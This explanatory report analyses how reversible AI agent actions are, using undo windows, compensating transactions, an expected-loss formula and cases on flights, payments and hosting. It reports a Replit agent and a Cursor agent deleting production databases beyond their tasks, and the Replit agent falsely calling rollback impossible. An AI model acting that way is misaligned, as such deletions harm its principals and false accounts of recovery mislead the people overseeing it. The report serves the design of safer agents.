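# Degrees of reversibility in AI agent actions: cost, time and the cooperation of others

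## What it means for an action to be partly reversible

The reversibility of an AI agent's action is the degree to which someone can undo it. Companies that build or run agents use reversibility to decide which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's consent first. Most mistakes are partly reversible. A person can undo them for a fee, within a day, or if a bank agrees, for example, but some effects often remain.

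An AI agent is an AI model that operates other software to get a task done and chooses its own steps as it goes. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the expense through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy. A *tool call* is a request the agent makes to outside software, such as to edit a file, send a message or make a payment.

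The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Some principals can recover from an action much more easily than others. A database administrator can restore a deleted table from a backup that an ordinary employee cannot open, so the same deletion is much more serious for the employee. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, therefore judge recovery by the authority and recovery tools that the principal already has.

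An *action tier* is a class of actions under one rule: the agent may act alone, must notify the principal, must ask first, or must not act. Anthropic's products have a simple version, in which users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user can, for example, let Claude read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. An *approval gate* is the check that holds an action until a person or a rule allows it. Gating every action is cautious, but Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. This has led to interest in sorting actions by how well someone can undo them, as Waghmare and Sufi do with a five-class scale for tool calls.

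### A file edit, a flight and a payment

Two edits that leave a file in the same wrong state can differ in how hard they are to undo. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes a rewind command that returns files to their state at an earlier point in the session. Using it takes a few keystrokes and nobody else's permission. But rewind tracks only the edits Claude makes with its file-editing tools. It won't undo a change the agent makes by running a shell command, and it usually misses edits by subagents, the helper agents that work on parts of a task. Claude Code also deletes the snapshots rewind uses, by default about 30 days after the session last saved one.

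Undoing an action can also cause new damage. If a colleague has worked on the file since the agent edited it, restoring the whole earlier version erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi found this in every test where a whole-file rollback followed a later edit.

Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong day. Under a federal rule described in the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, if a ticket is bought at least seven days before departure, the airline must either let the passenger cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the seat for 24 hours without payment. Delta offers the refund. After 24 hours, according to Delta's *Cancel or Refund Your Flight*, a passenger who cancels a non-refundable ticket gets credit for future travel, less any cancellation fee, and the credit normally expires a year after purchase. The travel site Thrifty Traveler puts the fee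 for a domestic basic economy ticket at $99. For a $300 ticket of this type, the principal can get a $300 refund in the first 24 hours, $201 in Delta credit after that, and nothing once the plane has left.

An *undo window* is the period during which an action can be reversed in a particular way. It can depend on details that an agent has no obvious reason to notice. For example, the federal 24-hour rule does not apply to tickets from online travel agencies, so an agent that books the same seat on one of those sites may lose the option to cancel for free.

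Reversing a payment to the wrong person may depend on someone who would rather keep the money. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an autonomous trading agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, answered a stranger's plea for a small donation by sending its entire holding of one token. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the holding at $441,000 and places the case among the risks of irreversible blockchain transactions. The ledger entry can fairly be called irreversible, but the recipient could have sent the tokens back at any time. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold part of them for about $40,000.

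Specialists disagree even about whether sending an email is reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, list a sent email among the actions that an agent can make up for, in this case by sending a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat content deliberately delivered to outsiders as impossible to recall, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They differ over what should count as undoing an email, and a figure like 0.8% depends heavily on that definition.

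### Restoration and compensation

*Restoration* returns the affected state to what it was before the action. Zhai and colleagues consider an action reversible in this strict sense if a second action exactly cancels its effect, as deleting a newly created file cancels its creation. For restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the principal can write it back without another person's intervention, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file edit can meet all three conditions, but a mistaken payment cannot, since the recipient already has the money and may have spent it.

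*Compensation* is a further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent of the earlier state without restoring it exactly. The $201 of flight credit is compensation. Somebody has to judge whether the equivalent is acceptable, which restoration does not require. A frequent Delta passenger may regard the credit as nearly as good as money, while someone who flies once in three years will probably lose it.

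The idea comes from database research, in Garcia-Molina and Salem's *SAGAS* (1987). A database transaction is a group of changes that the system applies completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the system usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends. That works well for quick transactions, but one that runs for hours or days keeps other users waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, called a "saga", and letting other users' transactions run in between. For each step, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction. The system then guarantees that either every step finishes or, if the saga has to stop after step *j*, the compensating transactions run in reverse order, from step *j* back to step 1.

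A compensating transaction undoes its step "from a semantic point of view", in the paper's phrase, and need not return the database to its earlier state. Suppose, in the paper's airline example, that a flight has 40 reservations when the saga books a seat, which makes 41. Three other customers then book, which makes 44. If the saga now fails, restoring the old figure of 40 would also erase the other three customers' bookings, so the compensating transaction should subtract one and leave 43. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a later database paper, describes the purpose of compensation as removing a change that other transactions have already read while leaving those transactions' effects intact.

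Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledged that compensation has limits. To compensate for a letter, they suggest sending a second letter that explains the problem, and for a printed cheque, sending a stop-payment message to the bank. For a transaction that fires a missile, it may be impossible to write a compensating transaction. A compensating transaction can also fail because of a bug. One remedy they offer is for a programmer to repair it by hand, which they call inelegant but practical.

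In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) apply the method to AI agents. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but fails to get a car, so the user has paid for two parts of a trip that cannot go ahead. Agents choose their steps as they run, so it is impractical for developers to write recovery code for every path in advance. RAC instead logs each tool call. If retries and alternatives both fail, it works back through the log and runs the tool that reverses each call, such as "cancelFlight" for "bookFlight". Where RAC finds no such tool, it assumes that the original call had no side effects. Perera and colleagues describe this as a simplifying assumption, but it is an uncomfortable one, because harmless lookups have no reversing tool and neither does firing the missile. Pairing "bookFlight" with "cancelFlight" also leaves out the $99.

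### Putting a price on a mistake

Six quantities are enough to estimate roughly what a mistake costs the principal. The last column of the table gives invented but plausible values for a $10,000 payment that an agent sent to the wrong company.

| Symbol | Quantity | Mistaken payment |
|---|---|---|
| C | Reversal cost: money, labour and lost work spent on undoing the action | $100 |
| T | Time to restore: from the mistaken action to completed recovery | 10 days |
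| h | Interval harm per day: harm done between the action and its reversal | $50 |
| R | Residue: loss that remains after the reversal is complete | $0 |
| p | Probability that any third party whose help is necessary cooperates | 0.8 |
| L | Loss if the third party refuses | $10,000 |

Each dollar should go into only one row. In the flight example, the $99 fee belongs in C, and the drawback of holding credit that expires and works at only one airline belongs in R. The value of p is 1 for a file edit that the principal can undo alone.

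T starts when the agent makes the mistake, even if nobody notices until later, because that is when the harm starts. Suppose an agent changes a price in an online shop from $90 to $9 and the owner notices four days later. Correcting the price takes a minute, but T is four days and a minute, because the shop was selling at the wrong price the whole time. T therefore includes both the time to notice the mistake and the time to repair it, and better backups shorten only the repair. Late discovery can also mean missing the deadline for undoing the action. The 24 hours for cancelling a flight for free start at booking, so if an agent books a flight overnight, much of that time can pass before anyone reads its log.

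The following formula is this report's own bookkeeping and not a published result:

**expected loss from a mistake = p(C + hT + R) + (1 − p)(C + L)**

With probability p, the third party cooperates, and the principal pays for the reversal and bears both the harm done in the meantime and any that remains afterwards. With probability 1 − p, the third party refuses, and the principal loses L in addition to the C spent on the attempt. L must include any harm from waiting for the refusal.

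For the mistaken payment, if the recipient cooperates, the loss is $100 + ($50 × 10) + $0 = $600, and 0.8 × $600 = $480. If the recipient refuses, the loss is $100 + $10,000 = $10,100, and 0.2 × $10,100 = $2,020. The expected loss is therefore $2,500. The principal will probably recover the full payment within ten days, but about four-fifths of the expected loss comes from the 20% chance that the recipient refuses.

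In this case, raising p or limiting the payment would therefore save more than speeding up recovery. Cutting the recovery time from ten days to one would save $360. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 would save $950, and limiting the payment to $5,000 would save $1,000 with everything else unchanged. For a file edit with p equal to 1, the refusal term disappears, and the cost and speed of recovery matter much more.

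The formula leaves out harm to other people that money does not measure. If an agent sends a patient's records to the wrong address, the clinic can estimate its legal bill, but the sum does not include the patient's loss of privacy. The law can add some of other people's losses to the sum by requiring compensation. For example, the US Department of Transportation lets an airline cancel a first-class ticket from New York to Dubai that it accidentally sold for $1, but requires it to repay the fare and any reasonable, verifiable expenses the passenger incurred in reliance on the ticket, such as a non-refundable hotel room. The airline's C therefore includes the hotel bill but not the spoiled holiday.

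The formula also leaves out uncertainty about p. A value of 0.8 might be based on thousands of past requests for repayment, or it might be a guess. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1. The expected loss is then either $4,400 or $600, and the average is still $2,500, so the formula gives the same answer whether p is well known or hardly known. That may be tolerable for a single payment, but it is much less so for an agent that makes hundreds of payments under one rule, because an error in p affects all of them and does not average out.

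L can be just as uncertain. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported that the tokens Lobstar Wilde gave away were worth about $250,000, a little over half the OECD figure.

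## Deleted databases: when recovery depends on the hosting company

When an agent deletes a database, the owner may still be able to recover it, because hosting companies often keep copies of their customers' data. Whether a customer can get a copy back depends on how old it is, how long the company keeps it and who is able to restore it. In two cases, in July 2025 and April 2026, a coding agent deleted a live database and the owner at first believed the data was lost. Both owners got their data back, but one waited about two days. During that time, car rental companies that relied on the data had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

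### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was testing Replit, a platform where an agent builds apps from users' descriptions. According to a Fast Company account quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days on an app for a database of business contacts. He told it to freeze the code, and came back to find the records gone. Fortune (2025) reports that the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

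Lemkin announced the deletion on X on 18 July. In posts that the news site LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that Replit had called a rollback (returning the project to an earlier saved state) impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that "the rollback did work". Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by the technology site The Stack, also listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverts. The report that the agent wrongly called recovery impossible is therefore well supported.

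Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both could be loosely true if Lemkin used a tool that Replit runs. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, posted on 20 July that the platform had backups and a one-click restore for mistakes by the agent. If that restore covered this database, Lemkin could have recovered the data alone from the start, and the delay came mostly from his believing the agent.

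The data was back by 23 July, when Fortune published its report. The report mentions no permanent loss and no harm to the people and companies in the database. Replit has since stopped letting its agent modify production databases, which hold the live data of published apps.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database with the hosting company Railway. The fullest account of the database's deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on Saturday 25 April 2026. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes. In nine seconds, it deleted the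 Railway volume that held the production database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date, but the ABC News report by Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies that the deletion happened a day later.

Crane noticed the deletion quickly and within ten minutes had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and one of Cooper's colleagues in public posts on X. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old, so Crane used it.

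On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Every reservation from the previous three months was missing. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

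On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. (Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows his announcement dated Monday, perhaps because of a time difference.) Crane and Cooper both told ABC News that the restore took 30 minutes once they were in touch. It is less clear when Cooper learned of the deletion. In his post, Crane quotes an early reply from Cooper, then complains that Cooper has not responded publicly, but he later told ABC News that Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out.

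Either way, the technical repair was a small part of the recovery time. It took half an hour, less than 2% of the 30-odd hours that had passed when Crane wrote his post, and noticing the mistake took ten minutes at most. PocketOS spent nearly all the rest waiting for someone who could restore the data.

Crane and Railway also disagree about what the agent destroyed. Crane wrote that the backups were deleted with the volume, and quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface. He added that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that PocketOS had "all their data" again.

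If so, the database itself suffered almost no lasting damage. But restoring it could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental companies. PocketOS presumably also had to merge some records, since any bookings its customers entered over the weekend went into the three-month-old copy, not the one Railway recovered. Crane estimated that the cleanup would take weeks, but that was before the recovery, so it may have taken much less time.

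### An agent's own word on reversibility

The agents in both cases misjudged how reversible the deletion was. Replit's agent called it permanent when a working rollback existed. The PocketOS agent, which Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", and Railway reversed it within two days. The same explanation contains an error in the opposite direction: the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. (This is an agent's account of its own reasoning, so it deserves some caution too.)

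If an agent wrongly says an action is irreversible, the user may stop looking for a copy while the data can still be restored, or may start rebuilding records by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statement if he had known what he later learned. Fortune reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

The agent quite plausibly did not know that the database could be restored. The facts that determine whether a deletion is reversible are mostly outside the agent's session: which plan the customer pays for, how long the provider keeps backups, and whether it holds copies that customers never see. These facts also change. In 2025, according to Replit's guide, a rollback included database changes. By May 2026, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* described a rollback that leaves the database unchanged by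 default, can include the development database if the user ticks a box, and never restores the production database, which needs a separate procedure. The agent's claim that a rollback could not restore the database was therefore false in July 2025 but would be true of a production database today. An agent that had learned the old documentation would now wrongly expect a rollback to restore a production database.

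People and dashboards can also be wrong. Crane believed his recent backups were gone, and Railway's interface gave him good reason to. The best evidence that a deletion is reversible is a successful trial restore, made before the agent gets the power to delete anything. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system with a related check. Before an action runs, the system verifies that a recovery method is available and that its conditions on freshness, retention and authorisation hold. It also holds a bond against the loss left after a restore.

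### Own backup, promised restore or favour

A principal can recover a deleted database from a backup it controls, through a restore the provider has promised, or through a restore the provider performs as a favour.

A backup is under the principal's control if the principal can restore it without asking anyone and the agent's command cannot delete it. The database host Supabase, for example, offers a command that writes a copy of the database, which the customer can store elsewhere. PocketOS did not control its backups on Railway in this sense, because one command deleted the data and, as far as Crane could see, the backups too. A private copy lacks everything entered since it was made, so PocketOS's three-month-old backup was missing the latest three months of data.

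With a promised restore, the provider commits to keeping copies for a set period, which is the undo window. In January 2025, Supabase's *Database backups* listed daily backups kept for 7 days on its Pro plan, 14 days on Team and up to 30 days on Enterprise. For an extra charge, customers could restore the database to almost any moment, losing at most about two minutes of data. Replit's *Data recovery* lists 7 days of history for production databases on its Core plan. Customers can therefore buy a longer undo window, though Replit charges for the storage the history uses on top of the subscription.

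As with the free flight cancellation, the time limit starts when the agent makes the mistake. This matters little when a whole database disappears, because somebody notices within minutes. It is a bigger problem if an agent deletes one table that the accounts department opens only at the end of each month. If the hosting plan keeps backups for 7 days, every copy containing the table may be gone three weeks before anyone looks for it.

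A promised restore may also be incomplete. Supabase warns that its database backups leave out files that customers keep in its separate storage service, so restoring an old backup doesn't bring back files deleted since. On Replit, a restore affects the whole database, so recovering one lost table also undoes the good changes in all the others. If the user restores the wrong backup, Replit still has the data it replaced, but the user needs help from Replit's support staff to get it back.

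A recovery promise on a help page is a weaker commitment than a clause in a contract, because the company can edit the page, as Replit did. Crane called for providers to publish binding recovery terms, and complained that "we're investigating" is no answer 30 hours after a deletion.

The PocketOS recovery looks more like a favour. Railway kept its disaster backups for its own emergencies, and Crane did not know whether he could have one until it arrived. A hosting company wants its customer back online, unlike the recipient of a mistaken payment, who gains by refusing to return it. But that doesn't oblige the company to help, and it may refuse the next customer.

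After Railway published its account of the PocketOS rescue, a customer with the username docrocket-mad posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* on its help forum. Twenty minutes earlier, a command had deleted the bookings, customer records and financial records of a children's science education business. The customer had no backups in the dashboard and asked Railway to check the disaster backups, as it had for PocketOS. The answer on the forum was that Railway could do nothing. PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume, which Railway treats as an infrastructure event and guards against. The command in this case had run inside the database and left the volume intact, so Railway regarded it as a valid action by the user.

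The two deletions look the same to the business, which loses its records either way. The forum answer is also incomplete, because an offsite copy of the volume from the day before should contain the missing records whichever command deleted them, unless Railway takes such copies only in certain circumstances. The customer accepted the distinction, began trying to rebuild the data from the database's internal log of changes, and said the PocketOS post had arguably made Railway's protection seem broader than it is.

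### One command, several degrees of reversibility

Until that week in April, whether a customer could undo a volume deletion on Railway depended on how it was requested. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it. If a program sent the command through Railway's API, the interface that software uses, the deletion ran at once and the customer had no way to undo it. Railway then extended the 48 hours to the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well. PocketOS lost a weekend to an agent's deletion command, but a customer can now cancel the same command from the same agent in moments.

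Even so, 48 hours is shorter than the 64 between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday.

We can use the formula from the previous section to roughly estimate how much the recovery arrangement matters. Suppose an agent deletes an online shop's database at noon. Each day without it costs the shop $2,000, and losing it for good would cost $100,000. The figures in the table, including the probabilities, are invented.

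| How the data comes back | C | T | R | p | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own copy from midnight | $200 | 6 hours | $1,000 | 1 | $1,700 |
| A promised restore, within the retention period | $100 | 3 hours | $0 | 0.99 | about $1,350 |
| A favour from the provider | $500 | 2 days | $0 | 0.5 | $52,500 |

The shop's own copy and the promised restore have similar expected costs. Using the shop's own copy loses the morning's orders, while the promised restore carries a small risk that the provider fails to deliver. The expected cost of relying on a favour is more than thirty times that of either, and almost all of the difference comes from p. If the provider agrees, the favour costs the shop only $4,500.

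An old private copy still helps in that position, because it limits the damage if the provider refuses. If the shop also had a month-old backup that cut the loss from a refusal to $30,000, the expected loss from relying on a favour would fall from $52,500 to $17,500. Similarly, PocketOS used a three-month-old backup to get the rental companies working again, with large gaps in their records, before Crane knew whether Railway could help.

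## A mistaken payment: when recipients may refuse

The recipient of a mistaken payment may sincerely believe they are entitled to keep the money, whereas a hosting company has no claim to its customer's data. One well-documented dispute involved human staff rather than an AI agent. In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and some of them refused to return about $500 million.

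### Citibank and the Revlon lenders

In 2016, Revlon took out a $1.8 billion loan due in September 2023. Citibank, as the lenders' agent, collected Revlon's payments and passed them on, according to the Second Circuit federal appeals court's opinion, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022). On 11 August 2020, five lenders were swapping their share of the loan for a share in a newer one. Revlon owed those five interest and, for convenience, decided to pay interest to all the lenders at the same time.

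In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest and perhaps only way to pay the interest was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, then divert the principal (the sum borrowed) to an internal account so that it never left the bank. To divert it, staff had to tick three boxes and enter the internal account's number for each, but they ticked only one.

The bank required three people to approve the transaction, and all three did because they shared the same wrong belief about the boxes. When one of them went to release the payment, a warning appeared that funds would leave the bank. It gave no amount, and he expected the interest to go out, so he clicked "YES". Citibank sent the lenders the planned $7.8 million in interest and $894 million of its own money.

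An employee noticed the mistake at about nine the next morning, during a routine check of the previous day's payments. By 2:25 p.m., Citibank had started asking for the money back. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other managers refused to return the roughly $500 million that their 126 clients had received.

The ten managers had a strong motive to refuse Citibank's request to return the money. Revlon appeared to be insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender that returned $100 million in cash would be left with a claim on Revlon that it could sell for only $20 million to $30 million. At those prices, returning the money would have cost the managers' clients $350 million to $400 million.

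Six of the ten managers did not know they had received the principal until Citibank told them the payment was a mistake. At Allstate, one of the other four, an employee had asked that morning, "Could this be a mistake?" She later testified that she meant a mistake in the report of the funds, not in the payment. None of the ten contacted Citibank or Revlon to find out.

### Discharge for value

The law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake, as Park (2022), one of the three appeal judges, wrote in a separate opinion. But a recipient may be able to keep the money after relying on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. The ten managers used a different defence, "discharge for value", which applies when a creditor receives payment of a genuine debt from someone other than the debtor. The creditor can keep the money if it made no misrepresentation and had no notice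 of the mistake.

New York's highest court adopted this defence in 1991, in a case about a much smaller payment. A company, Spedley, told its bank to repay a loan from another bank, Banque Worms, and then cancelled the instruction. Spedley's bank sent Banque Worms nearly $2 million anyway. The court let Banque Worms keep it, because the loan was due and Banque Worms had no reason to suspect an error. The court wanted wire transfers to be final, so that a creditor in this position "should not have to wonder whether it may retain the funds".

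Citibank sued the managers within ten days of the payment, and the trial took place by video in December 2020. Early in 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the managers. Their clients had received exactly what Revlon owed them, and nobody had misled Citibank. Furman also found that the managers had reasonably believed the payment was intentional, since it seemed much less likely that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had made an unprecedented mistake of nearly $1 billion.

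The appeals court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022. It held that the defence protects only a creditor who is entitled to the money when it arrives. Banque Worms was entitled to its payment, but Revlon's lenders had no right to repayment for another three years.

The court also held that the managers had notice of the mistake. On its reading of New York law, recipients have notice if the facts they know would lead a prudent person, with something to lose from a mistake, to make inquiries, even if they honestly and reasonably believe the payment is genuine. A call to Citibank would have revealed the mistake, and the court listed four facts that should have prompted one. Citibank had not sent the advance notice that the loan agreement required for early repayment. Revlon did not seem to have $1 billion. If it did, it could have bought back much of the loan far more cheaply on the market.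 Only four days earlier, Revlon had launched an elaborate exchange of other debts to stop this same loan from falling due early, which made no sense if it was about to pay the loan off.

Two courts studied the same facts carefully and reached opposite conclusions, so in August 2020 Citibank could not have known whether it had a right to the money or when it would get it back.

### What the mistake cost Citibank

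Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reports that by 16 December 2022 Citibank had settled with all ten remaining parties. The time to restore the disputed money was therefore about 857 days, or 28 months, compared with about 15 hours to notice the mistake.

Meanwhile, Citibank could not use the $500 million. If it could have earned 1% a year, the interval harm was nearly $12 million. The reversal cost included three lawsuits, a trial and an appeal. Even if the legal fees ran to tens of millions of dollars, they were small compared with the sum at stake. The residue depends on the terms of the settlements and would be close to zero if the lenders repaid everything.

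After Citibank lost the trial, its parent company, Citigroup, added $390 million to its expenses for the last quarter of 2020, which reduced its profit by $323 million after tax (Citigroup, 2021). Fox Business' *Botched Revlon deal forces Citigroup to take another $390M hit* links the expense to the ruling. The $390 million is better understood as an estimate of the loss if the lenders never returned the money, which is L in the expected-loss formula, so it shouldn't be counted as interval harm.

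L was less than $500 million, because losing the trial made Citigroup a creditor of Revlon in the lenders' place (Bloomberg, *Citigroup Restates Earnings After Writing Down Revlon Loan*). At 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, a $500 million claim was worth $100 million to $150 million, which would make L $350 million to $400 million. The $390 million expense falls within that range. L may well have grown during the appeal, because Revlon filed for bankruptcy in June 2022 and a second loss would have left Citibank with a claim on a bankrupt company.

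Soon after Citibank sued, the trial court barred the managers from moving the disputed money, and they agreed to extend the order until the trial. Without the order, they could have passed the money on to their investors, and Citibank might have had to pursue hundreds of other people even after winning its appeal.

A single dispute of this size doesn't show how often recipients refuse. These lenders had a genuine debt to point to and hundreds of millions of dollars to lose, and most people who receive a stranger's money by mistake have neither. *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (Dickinson Law, 2022), whose author researched a brief for the appeal, identifies five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. Those reports don't give a refusal rate either, because mistakes that recipients promptly correct may never become public.

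### Recalling an ordinary bank transfer

Most mistaken payments are far smaller, and recovering one starts with a report to the customer's own bank. The *ePayments Code* (2022), issued by the financial regulator the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sets out what banks that have signed up to it must do when a consumer sends money to the wrong account.

The customer's bank first decides whether there was a genuine mistake. If so, it must ask the receiving bank to return the money. It must send this request as soon as reasonably possible, and no later than five business days after the customer's report, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *ASIC updates the ePayments Code*. The receiving bank then has five business days to acknowledge the request and say whether the account holds enough money, according to Qudos Bank's *Mistaken real time payment*. Two weeks can therefore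 pass between the report and any confirmation that the money is still there.

If the money is still in the recipient's account and both banks agree the payment was a mistake, the next step depends on how soon the customer reported it. The table is based on a fact sheet from the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which handles disputes between customers and banks.

| Time from payment to report | What the receiving bank does | Can the recipient stop the return? |
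|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 business days | Returns the money | No |
| 10 business days to 7 months | Freezes the money and gives the recipient 10 business days to show a right to it | Only by showing a right to it |
| More than 7 months | Asks the recipient to agree | Yes, by refusing |

For the middle period, the consumer legal service CCLSWA's *Mistaken internet banking payments* gives a waiting time of 42 days.

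ASIC's *Review of the ePayments Code* (2021) explains that the rules favour the recipient more as time passes because returning the money becomes more burdensome or harmful for them. Someone who finds an extra $2,000 in their account on Tuesday can return it on Wednesday without much trouble, but after eight months they may have spent it on rent.

Whether the recipient has a say in returning the money can therefore depend on how often the principal checks its accounts. A company that reviews its agent's payments every Friday will find a mistake well within ten business days. If it checks only at the end of the month, a mistake made on the 1st will already be in the middle period. Citibank's daily check would easily meet the ten-day deadline.

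The procedure can't recover money that has left the recipient's account, but the receiving bank must then make "reasonable endeavours" to get it back, for example by arranging for the recipient to repay in instalments. The Code has no rule on which bank, if either, must bear the loss if this fails, although AFCA can award compensation where it considers that fair. ASIC has excluded scams from the procedure, partly because scammers generally withdraw the money before the banks can secure it, according to an ASIC statement quoted in Information Age's *Updated ePayments Code addresses digital payments*.

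Mistakes by AI agents fit these rules imperfectly. In its 2021 review, ASIC proposed defining a mistaken payment as one where the consumer makes a genuine error in typing the account details. If an agent miscopies a digit from an invoice, the payment might qualify. But if it chooses the wrong supplier and enters that supplier's details correctly, the customer would probably have to ask the supplier for a refund. The review also considered whether to extend the Code's protections to small businesses, so the procedure may not cover payments made by a company's agent.

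Customers have much longer to report an unauthorised transaction, up to six years from when they learn of it, and the bank must normally finish investigating within 45 days. However, Clayton Utz notes that a transaction is unauthorised only if a third party made it without the customer's consent. A customer who had let an agent make payments would struggle to argue this. The Code also forbids customers to disclose their banking passcodes, except to services the bank has approved or promoted, so a customer who gave the agent a passcode may have an even weaker case.

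ASIC has not published a recovery rate to use as p. The yearly figures it collected from banks for 2015 to 2017 covered unauthorised transactions, not mistaken payments, and in 2021 it proposed to stop requiring even those. A company that wants a reliable p for its own payments will probably have to record its recall requests and their outcomes.

### Obliged, free to choose or opposed

A third party whose help the principal needs may be obliged to reverse an action, free to choose, or opposed to reversing it. An Australian bank must return a mistaken payment if it learns of the mistake within ten business days. The chance of recovery is then high, and the main risk is that the recipient's account is empty. Recovery probably takes a few weeks at most, because the Code sets deadlines for the banks.

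After seven months, the account holder can choose whether to return the money. Railway apparently had the same kind of choice when PocketOS asked for its data. The chance of success then depends on goodwill, reputation and how much trouble the request causes, and the principal can do little except ask. The delay is just as hard to predict, and if the account holder never replies, the principal doesn't know when to give up.

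The ten loan managers were opposed to returning the money. When a recipient is opposed, asking politely will almost certainly fail, so p becomes the probability of winning in court or reaching a settlement. The delay is then likely to be months or years.

A recipient can be legally required to return a mistaken payment and still refuse. The appeals court held that the law required the managers to return the money, but it still took Citibank 28 months to settle with them. Other managers, who had received the same kind of payment on the same day for the same loan, returned it when first asked. A legal right improves the chance of eventual recovery, but quick recovery usually requires a recipient who complies without a court order, or a bank that can return the money without asking the recipient.

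A recipient's power to refuse a return can also change before anyone notices the mistake. An Australian recipient who could not have stopped the return in the first week can refuse it after seven months. It is therefore safer to decide whether an agent may make a payment alone based on the power the recipient will have when the principal is likely to find a mistake, rather than on the day of the payment.

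A legal right to recover a payment is also worth less when the payment is small. Citibank could justify years of litigation over $500 million. But if an agent sends $10,000 to a company that refuses to return it, and a lawsuit would cost $15,000, the principal would lose another $5,000 by suing even if it won, unless the court ordered the company to pay the principal's legal costs.

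## Two formal measures: the time back and the price of going back

PocketOS waited two days for its data, and Citibank waited 28 months for its money. A Delta passenger can cancel a flight in minutes but may lose $99. Two older lines of research have measures for these delays and costs. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has one for how long it takes to return to an earlier state. The economics of investment has one for how much it costs to get out of a purchase.

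### Discounted reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to finish a task without needlessly disrupting their surroundings. They worked with gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves around a grid of squares. A *state* is a complete description of the grid at one moment, including the agent's own position. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reachability of state y from state x is

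**R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]**

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at most 1. "Max" means the agent follows the policy that makes the average highest. If no policy ever leads to y, R is 0.

In their experiments with discounting, Krakovna and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which gives these values:

| Steps needed to get back | Reachability |
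|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |
| No way back | 0 |

Discounting makes reversibility a matter of degree. If γ were 1, R would be the chance of ever getting back, which is 1 for every row except the last.

One way to picture γ is to imagine that the way back has a 1% chance of closing permanently at each step. R is then the chance of getting back before it closes. This resembles an undo window, although most real undo windows close on a known date.

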